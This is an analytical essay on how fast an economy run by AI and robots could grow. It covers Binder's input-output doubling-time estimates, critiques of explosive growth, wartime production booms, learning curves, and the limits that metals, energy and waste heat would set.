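*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, includes the whole supply chain. Its calculation uses American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, they show how much electricity and ore go into each dollar of aluminum.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The projection was good, but it covered only five years of ordinary growth, so it doesn't show how well the method would work if industries doubled every year.

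Binder starts with the 2017 tables, which list the goods that each of 398 industries uses up to make a dollar of output. Binder then adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs. A power company, for example, uses up little steel in a year but has a great deal of it in its plants and lines. Binder also includes the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which raises total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

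Part of every industry's output also has to replace what wears out, since equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value each year and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Finally, Binder assumes that all workers are replaced with robots and computers, which the economy also has to make.

If x lists the yearly output of every industry, the result is

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here A x is what industries use up, D x is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and B x is their total stock of capital. The last term, g B x, is the new capital that lets everything grow at rate g. There is no term for consumption because the economy reinvests everything. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which the equation can hold, and the solution also gives the size each industry must have.

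A made-up economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how to find g. It has no labor costs.

- Making $100 of machines a year uses up $50 of steel and requires $50 of machines.
- Making $100 of steel a year requires $200 of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which requires $50 of steel. The machine plants contain $50 of machines and the steel mills contain $100, for a total of $150. Replacing worn-out machines takes $15 of the new machines each year, which leaves $85 for expansion. The stock of machines grows at a rate of 85/150, or 0.57 a year.

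The same result follows from two equations, with s for steel output and m for machine output:

s = 0.5 m

m = (g + 0.1) × (2 s + 0.5 m)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives m = (g + 0.1) × 1.5 m, so g = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57. To keep growing at this rate, the economy has to put two-thirds of its new machines into steel mills. If it put more into machine plants, some of those plants would soon run out of steel.

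### Binder's growth rates

*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the full set of industries would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year if plants ran as much as they do now. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, so output would double in 15 months. If plants ran nearly nonstop, with breaks for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79 and output would double in under 11 months. Automated factories would probably run at least that much. Heavier use might wear out machines faster, but the added wear would lower the growth rate by only about 0.025.

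The American economy has little use for so much investment today because its supply of human workers is limited. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as the calculation becomes more realistic. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Plants run as now | Plants run nearly nonstop | Plants run every hour of the year |
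|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

**Robots and computing** add little to the doubling time because each robot replaces so much labor. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, since it hardly ever stops. If that labor is worth $30 an hour, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy can't double that fast because robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Most of the investment goes into buildings, machinery and metals.

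If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time with plants running as they do now would rise from 15 months to 25. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

**Construction delays.** The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses to a delay. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, a stock of machines left unused for a year could have grown to 2.2 times its size. In the two-industry example, a half-year wait before each new machine starts work would lower the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.44 and raise the doubling time from 15 months to 19.

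The table assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end, so six months corresponds to a year-long project. Chip fabs and large power lines take much longer. With average delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, output would double in 18 months instead of 11, before allowing for mining costs or consumption. Long delays slow growth a good deal but don't stop it, because companies can start many projects at once.

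People will presumably want to consume some of the output. If an economy consumes half of what it could have added to its capital, its growth rate halves and its doubling time doubles. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and consumption would grow at the same rate as the economy.

The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of saving, in which growth equals

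(g − ρ) / η

where ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now instead of later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. If ρ is small, people save nearly everything when η is 1 and about half when it is 2. Those rates seem very high compared with what people save today, but the model assumes an investment return of more than 50 percent a year. If people feared that war or some other disaster would wipe out their investments, ρ would be larger and they would save less.

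### Why the first doubling takes longer

Growing this fast requires a different mix of industries from today's. Construction, machinery, primary metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics make up about 10 percent of American output, compared with 62 percent in the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Machinery alone rises from 1 percent to 17 percent.

Suppose a tenth of the economy doubles every 1.2 years and the rest doesn't grow. If total output starts at 1, the growing part has to increase from 0.1 to 1.1 before the total reaches 2. That is an elevenfold increase, or about three and a half doublings.

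| Total output | Growing part | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | from 0.1 to 1.1 | 4.2 years |
| from 2 to 4 | from 1.1 to 3.1 | 1.8 years |
| from 4 to 8 | from 3.1 to 7.1 | 1.4 years |

In this example, only the total's growth speeds up. The growing part doubles every 1.2 years throughout, but at first it is too small to affect the total much.

Binder used a more detailed model with 71 industries, which follows the economy from its present mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix. Binder measured progress mainly by electricity output, because every industry uses electricity. In the model, this output doubles in about four years and again in another two.

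Machinery and metals grow much faster than that, because the economy makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Electricity is already a large industry, so there is less room to redirect what exists, and each new power plant takes a lot of capital. With plants running nearly nonstop and no construction delays, the first doubling takes 2.4 years in the model. Average delays of a few months raise this to about four years.

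Saving more speeds up growth only until about 70 percent of output goes into investment. Beyond that, the machinery and construction industries can't use more money until they have expanded. Tearing down old buildings for materials doesn't help much either, since most are homes and other structures people still need.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

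The transition could also start late. The model begins with AI and robots that can already do every job, and with investors ready to build. In reality, companies would first have to find out which robots work well and set up production. Binder argues that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a three-year delay would matter for predicting what happens after it arrives, because the time to the first doubling would rise from four years to seven.

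### Fixed recipes and hidden bottlenecks

Binder assumes the production methods of 2017, which probably overstates the long-run doubling times. Those methods are designed for human workers and include offices, break rooms and driver's cabs that robots wouldn't need. Companies also buy expensive machines to save on wages, and they would buy fewer if labor were nearly free. Extending the calculation to methods that suit robots gives doubling times of four to eight months. This result is more speculative because it depends on how cheaply companies could build equipment that only has to last a few years. Production costs may also fall as companies gain experience, though scarce materials could raise them.

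The result doesn't depend much on the country. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation for 18 industrialized countries with a coarser set of 45 industries and free labor. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. The comparison is a useful check on the American data, but all these estimates use the same method and would share its errors.

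More seriously, averages can hide a bottleneck. The tables treat a dollar of machinery as the same whether it buys a forklift or a machine that grinds gears for robot joints. If the economy needs more gear grinders, the calculation in effect treats forklift factories as able to make them. The capital data also combine the 398 industries into about 70 broader groups, so a leading-edge fab is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as factories that make much simpler electronics.

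Chips are the most obvious candidate for a hidden bottleneck. One reader of Binder's analysis objected that even if most industries could double in a year, production of the most advanced chips might not. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital the economy needs, even if chips are expensive, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He also said that he hadn't looked at the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

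The reply is stronger for an economy that has already adapted to fast growth than for the transition. An economy with plenty of mirror factories and lithography plants can start twice as many fabs each year. Today only ASML makes EUV machines, it plans to raise output by about 30 percent a year, and money alone can't change that quickly.

How soon chips would run short depends mainly on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder assumes that a server with eight H100 chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. By the end of 2026, AI data centers may have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s. If all of them did this work, they could replace 650 million people, nearly four times the American workforce, so chips wouldn't limit the early transition. But this assumption rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If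 an AI worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could replace only 6.5 million people, and chips would be scarce from the start.

Even a large surplus would last only a few doublings, after which computing power would have to grow as fast as the rest of the economy. The earlier estimate for chipmaking equipment suggests computing power could still double every 16 months once all the EUV machines were making AI chips, as long as chips kept improving. That is close to the 14 months in Binder's calculation with construction delays. Chips might therefore slow an industrial explosion only moderately if AI workers need as little computing as Binder assumes.

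Specialized robot parts could also be an early bottleneck. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation. Denain and Rivière, who counted the gearboxes and factories needed, consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years. The two estimates are fairly close, but the lower one is based on individual parts that Binder's tables average together.

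### Work that people still have to do

Full automation is a strong assumption, since a few tasks might remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because everyone whose job had been automated could do the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. By then, AI might be able to do the remaining tasks too.

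The arithmetic is right if "one task in 20" means a twentieth of all working hours. Going by the transition example above, a 20-fold increase would also take about nine years, which leaves a lot of time to automate the remaining tasks.

But people can't always switch jobs that easily. If the remaining work were adjusting lithography mirrors, a million former truck drivers couldn't do it without years of training, even with AI instructions. The work might also be in a different country. A shortage of specialists could slow some industries well before total output had grown 20-fold, and every industry that bought from them would slow too.

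Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument about research matters less here, because Binder's calculation doesn't require new ideas. Slow research would mainly keep the doubling time from shrinking.

### The case against explosive growth

Economists who write about explosive growth usually define it as world GDP growing 30 percent a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson concluded that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth, though he acknowledged that world GDP has never grown nearly that fast.

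The economist Samuel Hammond disagrees in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only temporarily. His essay predates Binder's work and applies to some parts of that work better than others.

One of Hammond's arguments is about diminishing returns. In a simple growth model, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α. If α is 1, doubling capital doubles output, and growth can continue forever at the same rate. If α is slightly lower, each addition to capital yields less than the last and growth fades. With an α of 0.9, for example, doubling capital raises output by only 87 percent. Growth models can avoid this by including research that makes capital more productive, but Hammond doubts that the returns to research will hold up.

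Binder's calculation in effect sets α to 1, which is reasonable as long as mines, power plants, robots and factories all grow together. Returns diminish when one input grows much faster than the others, as in Hammond's example of Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers makes each additional worker worth little. However, land and mineral deposits can't grow, so α could fall below 1 as the economy got very large.

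Hammond also argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outpace consumption, profits would collapse, and the economy would be left with something like China's empty cities. This is a good reason to doubt that private investors would reinvest everything for long, since they expect to sell something eventually.

But there is a lot of unmet demand. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Governments might also want factories for military reasons, even if consumers didn't want the products. The constraint Hammond describes therefore seems more likely to limit how long an industrial explosion lasts than to prevent it from starting.

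Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder estimates physical output, such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and doesn't try to convert it into GDP. The two can differ a lot, because goods get cheaper as they become abundant, and people then spend a larger share of their money on other things. If physical goods stayed at a fifth of all spending and their output doubled while services didn't grow, GDP would rise by only about 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.15). Factories could then double their output every year without GDP growth reaching the 30 percent threshold. Hammond finds it hard to imagine 30 percent GDP growth lasting, and may be right even if Binder is also right about steel and electricity.

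Hammond's point about institutions applies to both measures. He compares rapid growth in a rich economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles per hour in four seconds, which would kill a passenger who could easily survive going from 0 to 60 in the same time. Courts, planning offices and property law would have to cope with an economy that rebuilt itself every year or two, and input-output tables don't show whether they could. The best precedent, China's boom, was much slower. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year, which doubles output in a little over seven years, and China could copy technology that richer countries already had.

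## What do past production booms and learning curves show?

In the fastest production booms of the Second World War, output doubled every five to eight months. This growth usually took a year or more to begin and lasted only about three years. Production also became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. If robots and factories got cheaper in the same way, an industrial explosion would speed up over time, but wartime cost data suggest this effect could be weak.

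### How fast output rose

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubled in a year. FPV drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers through a video link.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
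| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The drone figure, a factor of 1.32, is probably too low. It is close to the recent growth of all drones worldwide, including civilian ones, whereas production of FPV drones rose from almost nothing to over 2 million a year.

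Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For today's robots, that would mean doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones. The true range could plausibly be much wider, since the multiplier depends on how fast output was growing beforehand. Rubber output, for example, was flat before the war, so its growth factor was multiplied by 4.65.

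These averages hide very uneven growth. WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production* lists 331 American tanks and self-propelled guns in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output rose twelvefold, then sixfold, then by 18 percent, which averages to the table's factor of 4.47 a year. In 1944 it fell by 40 percent because the army needed fewer tanks, so nobody knows how long the industry could have kept growing.

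Aircraft production grew for longer. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. *Aircraft and Equipment* gives official production totals of 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, almost exactly one doubling a year. Counting planes understates the growth, because nearly half of those made in 1941 were trainers, compared with 8 percent in 1944. Levenson's *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that monthly output by weight grew from about 4 million pounds in early 1941 to about 100 million in 1944. That is a doubling about every eight months.

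Peacetime booms have been slower. Davidson and Hadshar give doubling times of about two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. In one of the largest expansions of heavy industry ever, China's steel output grew from about 130 million tons in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010, doubling about every four years.

### The wait before production

Growth rates leave out the time before production starts, and for synthetic rubber that time was long. In August 1940 the American government asked Union Carbide to find ways to make the main ingredients. The company had a process within six months, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Synthetic Rubber*. In August 1941 the government authorized a plant at Institute, West Virginia, and soon raised its planned capacity from 10,000 tons a year to 80,000. The first rubber left the site on March 31, 1943 (West Virginia Public Broadcasting's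 *March 31, 1943, the First Buna-S Synthetic Rubber Shipped at Institute*), 31 months after the request and 19 months after the authorization.

US output of the main type of synthetic rubber rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. Japan had cut off most of the natural supply, so while synthetic production grew, the United States relied on stockpiles, scrap and lower consumption. To save tires, the government's Rubber Survey Committee recommended gasoline rationing, a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and an average of no more than 5,000 miles per car.

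Other industries started sooner. Chrysler agreed to run a new tank plant in August 1940 and dedicated it the following April. American yards launched the first Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship, in September 1941, a year after British shipbuilders arrived with plans for a similar vessel. Aircraft took longer because they were more complicated. Most wartime models took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth plane, and more than another year to reach the 500th. Ford's huge Willow Run bomber plant made almost nothing in its first two years.

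Nearly every plane that the United States built in large numbers during the war was already in development by June 1940, before the production boom began. Humanoid robots are also already in development today, and a robot factory takes about as long to build as the tank plant did. A leading-edge chip fab takes longer to build than any of these wartime plants did.

### What made the booms possible

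Aircraft manufacturers employed many more workers, and each one produced much more. According to Levenson's figures, airframe plants employed 146,000 people in January 1941 and 840,000 in May 1944, or 5.7 times as many. Monthly output per worker rose from 21 pounds of airframe to 96, or 4.6 times. Multiplying the two gives a 26-fold increase, very close to the increase in total weight produced. Robots could supply the extra labor in an AI-driven boom, but extra labor accounted for only about half of the growth in aircraft production.

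Car companies provided much of the rest of what the aircraft industry needed. At the peak, they managed half of all aircraft engine workers. Converting a plant was still a lot of work, since Ford could use only about a tenth of its existing tools for aircraft engines. Drone makers in Ukraine had an easier start, because they could assemble drones in small workshops from parts that other companies already made. Car plants could also switch to making humanoid robots, but there is no comparable spare industry for EUV mirrors.

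The government also took over most of the financial risk. It controlled about 51 synthetic rubber plants, and the companies that ran them shared their patents, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). NIST, the American standards institute, says the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb. Strong demand for AI could replace some of this support, but rival AI companies have little reason to share patents, and chipmakers still worry about building too much. Guaranteed government orders might solve that second problem. Even small orders can help, since the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls trial orders the most practical of the prewar preparations.

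Some of the know-how came from abroad. The British shipbuilders brought their plans along with an order for 60 ships (Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*), and American rubber research built on earlier German work (Chemical Market Analytics' *Synthetic Rubber*). AI should spread know-how better than wartime engineers did, because every factory could use the same model, but it couldn't copy a robot or a process that nobody had yet developed.

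The biggest difference is that a wartime industry could draw on the rest of the economy. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) reports that government purchases rose from 9 percent of American GDP to 44 percent during the war, and that aircraft alone reached a tenth of prewar GDP. Aircraft plants could take workers, aluminum and machine tools from other uses. An industrial explosion could begin that way too, but it would soon have to expand the suppliers as fast as the robot factories. The wartime doubling times are therefore a better guide to the first few years of growth in robots or chips than to growth in the whole economy.

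### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making a given plane fell as the total number built went up. The pattern, now called Wright's law or the learning curve, is

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, Z is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Z lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), the learning rate. With b at 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20 percent.

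Suppose a humanoid robot costs $50,000 once manufacturers have made 100,000 of them. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost falls to $40,000 after 200,000 robots, $32,000 after 400,000 and $25,600 after 800,000, so three doublings cut it roughly in half. Those doublings take one, two and four years if manufacturers make 100,000 robots every year, but about a year each if their output doubles every year.

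Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The last column converts them into learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as transistors and memory chips | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50 percent |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29 percent |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29 percent |
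| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50 percent |
| Robots | 1 | 50 percent |

Solar panels, in the energy group, have had a learning rate of around 20 percent. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't publish its raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar don't consider it trustworthy. Their list also includes Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law and the whole economy, but those measure returns to research, so they aren't learning rates in Wright's sense.

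### Experience or the passage of time?

Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a manufacturer's experience, such as better materials from another industry. A steady fall with time is often called Moore's law, after the best-known example. It is hard to tell apart from a fall with experience when output grows exponentially, because cumulative production then grows at a steady rate too.

If a product's output doubles every two years while its cost falls 20 percent over the same period, Wright's law fits perfectly, with a learning rate of 20 percent. So does a rule that the cost falls by about 11 percent a year regardless of output. Their predictions differ only when growth changes. If robots made output double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20 percent fall in cost each year, while the other rule would still predict 11 percent.

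Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose costs fall 5 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production, and sales grow 10 percent a year, with half of that growth due to lower prices. Sales double about every seven years, and costs fall 29 percent in that time. A researcher who plotted cost against total production would find a learning rate of 29 percent, even though experience had no effect on costs.

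Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War to get around both problems. The military bought what it needed for the next battle, mostly without regard to cost, and its orders rose and fell sharply instead of growing exponentially. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked in September 1943 and then dropped, but the hours of work per vehicle kept falling as the total number built rose.

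The table gives the learning rates they found, first with experience as the only explanation and then with a separate trend over time.

| Wartime data | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16 percent | 14 percent | 33 percent |
| Full unit cost of 523 military products | 7 percent | 4 percent | 60 percent |
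| Contract prices | 12 percent | 7 percent | 54 percent |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The results varied a lot between products, and the contract-price estimate is statistically weak. They also had no monthly data on research, and research may have caused some of the apparent learning.

Ilzetzki points out another problem with older studies. The government preferred plants it expected to deliver quickly, so large orders could be a result of a plant's improvement rather than its cause. To isolate the effect of demand, he used changes in demand for whole classes of aircraft, such as a shift from fighters to bombers, which depended on military strategy. A 1 percent increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, and the effect was larger in plants already running near capacity. Those plants introduced production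 lines, gave more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. Automated factories could use the first two measures but could not gain from reduced absenteeism.

### What the Liberty ships add

Liberty ships are the classic example of learning by doing because the hours of work per ship fell so quickly. Early studies credited most of this to experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the original records and found that the estimated learning rate depended heavily on whether he counted the yards' investment in new equipment. As Lafond and colleagues summarize his result, most of the improvement in labor productivity came from the added capital. Some of the rest came from building lower-quality ships, which took less time.

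In an industrial explosion, companies would have to make that added equipment, and growth estimates such as Binder's already include its cost. Treating the whole fall in hours as learning would double-count the equipment, because the labor it saved would be added to those estimates as a gain that required no investment.

A later study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007), found that the shipyards lost little or none of what they had learned, even though workers often quit, so never forgetting might have given an AI little advantage. AI may help more by improving management. A wartime study cited by Lafond and colleagues found that the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship, so an AI that brought the best yard's methods to the others could have saved a lot of work.

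### How learning shortens doubling times

If robots and factories cost half as much to build, the same industry can build twice as many each year, so its growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before this happens.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total is

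3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 6 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so physical limits have to stop the acceleration before then. In general, the limit is 2 × k × T, where T is the time the first doubling takes and k is the number of doublings before the growth rate doubles. Forethought's range of one to five doublings gives limits of 2 to 10 years. (If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the limit for three doublings would be just under five years.)

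Energy provides a rough stopping point. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use up to 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 10,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach 10,000 terawatts after nine doublings. The table shows how long these would take, with and without a six-month minimum for each doubling, which is roughly the time it takes to build a robot factory in China.

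| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Learning rate | Limit with no physical constraints | Time for nine doublings | Time with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 2 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 21 percent | 6 years | 5.3 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 13 percent | 10 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 7 percent | 20 years | 9 years | 9 years |

Without the minimum, output in the top row is doubling in about a day and a half by the end. With the minimum, the time required is five to seven years across Forethought's whole range, so the learning rate matters much less than it first appears.

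Davidson and Hadshar get much faster growth by counting doublings from the number of humanoid robots, which was below 100,000 when they wrote. They think sunlight could power 100 trillion robots, which is about 30 doublings away. If the cost halves with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall to a few hours. They point out that some animals with brains reproduce quickly, with fruit fly populations doubling in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But robots need mines, power plants and factories, which already exist in large numbers and have far fewer doublings left. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that these could hold growth back if they got cheaper more slowly than robots.

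Learning depends on total past production, and old industries have a lot of it. A steel industry that has long grown 2 percent a year has already made about 50 times its current yearly output. If its output then doubled every year, its total production would take about five years to double. If costs fell 20 percent with each doubling of total production, they would halve only after about eight doublings of yearly output, rather than the roughly three needed if total production grew as fast as yearly output.

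The familiar 20 percent rate may also be too high for an automated economy. In the wartime data, it measures the fall in hours of work, and labor would be a small cost once robots did the work. The full cost of the 523 military products fell by only 7 percent per doubling. At that pace, the growth rate would double only after about ten doublings, and energy use would already have reached the assumed ceiling by then. The 7 percent figure could be too low, because many wartime contracts gave manufacturers little reason to cut costs. AI researchers could also make machines cheaper before more of them are built, but learning curves provide little evidence of how large that gain would be.

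## What limits do materials, energy and heat set?

Earth has enough metal and sunlight for an industrial economy many times larger than today's. Oil would run short within two doublings of today's economy, and waste heat alone would warm the planet noticeably after about six. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power with batteries would slow growth, lengthening Binder's fastest doubling time from about 11 months to about 18, though better technology might eventually allow doublings within weeks.

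### Metals

Growth makes metals more expensive because miners usually dig up the best ore first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that if an ore contains half as much metal, a mine needs to process twice as much rock and use twice as much equipment per ton of metal. Smelting costs stay the same, because smelters start from a concentrate of standard purity.

Copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would therefore take roughly another 800 million tons, and miners would have to use ore with about 0.37 percent copper.

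The table shows how much capital it would take to mine a ton of each metal, compared with today, as the economy grew.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The last copper figure is uncertain. By then the ore would contain about 0.15 percent copper, and below about 0.1 percent the copper no longer forms separate grains. Its atoms are instead held within ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment, and it makes up 8 percent of Earth's crust. An aluminum wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

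Increases in the capital that mines need per ton barely slow growth in the model because mining is only about 1 percent of output, as Binder notes. Even if copper and nickel mines needed two to three times as much capital per ton, and iron mines 1.5 times as much, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, adding about eight days to the doubling time.

But the model measures how much mines cost and includes little about how quickly companies could open them. If the world's capital doubled in four years, miners would have to supply about 200 million tons of copper a year, almost nine times what they produce now. The real requirement would be lower, since a fast-growing economy would build factories and power plants but few other buildings. Mining would still have to grow several-fold in a few years, and a large mine can take more than a decade to open. Metals therefore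 seem more likely to delay the first doublings than to limit how large the economy eventually gets.

Davidson and Hadshar are less worried about shortages, partly because innovation has made up for past ones. They also note that human bodies consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a capable robot shouldn't need scarce ones. The argument from past innovation is weaker for an industrial explosion, because that innovation happened while the economy was doubling every few decades. An economy that doubled every year would need substitutes much sooner.

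### Rare earths and gallium

For a few materials, the near-term risk is that production depends on one or two countries. Dysprosium makes up 2 to 4 percent of the strong magnets that motors need at high temperatures, and most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Because it always occurs mixed with other rare earths, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted elements to get enough. Manufacturers could use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would be bigger and heavier.

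Gallium, which is used in power electronics and radio chips, has a similar problem. China makes nearly all of the world's newly refined supply, as a byproduct of aluminum production. It banned exports to the United States in December 2024 but later suspended the ban. Refineries elsewhere could recover gallium, since bauxite from many countries contains it, but they would first have to install the equipment. A cutoff could delay production for a few years without limiting it permanently.

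### Oil, gas and coal

Oil differs from metal because people burn most of it. They have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Roughly 500 billion barrels went into building today's capital.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates in its main text that oil largely runs out at a fourfold expansion, but an appendix puts the limit at about twofold. The difference seems to be that only the lower figure includes the oil people would keep burning for transport and other uses during the expansion. Quadrupling the capital stock means adding three times what exists now. If each addition equal to the present stock takes 500 billion barrels, that uses all the remaining oil. With the other uses included, each addition takes 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, and the oil runs out when the economy is 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

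Natural gas would last until the economy was 8 to 10 times as large, and coal much longer. The climate is the tighter limit for both, so a growing economy would have good reasons to switch to solar or nuclear power well before it ran out of fuel.

One objection in the essay from the Foundation for American Innovation is that the kinds of resources we use now couldn't support 30 times today's GDP. If physical output grew 30-fold, there would certainly be too little oil. There would also be too little copper, since 30 times today's stock is about 24 billion tons and geologists estimate total resources at 5 to 6 billion. Iron, aluminum and sunlight are plentiful enough, so the economy could still get that large if it switched to them.

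### How much energy can people use on Earth?

The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight, or 120,000 terawatts. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match that. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. If total energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 290 years. At 15 percent it would take about 60 years, and if energy use doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years.

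Heat would become a problem sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which currently adds about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases add about 2.7. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a simple formula:

ΔT ≈ T × Q / ((1 − A) × S)

Here T is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square meter, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square meter). With these values, each watt of waste heat per square meter causes about 0.3 degrees of warming, so one degree takes 3.3 watts per square meter, or about 80 times today's energy use.

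The table uses the exact version of the formula and assumes that all the energy is new heat, as it is with fossil fuels and nuclear power.

| Energy use | Compared with today | Doublings, rounded | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | 1 time | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 1,700 terawatts | about 80 times | 6 | 1 °C |
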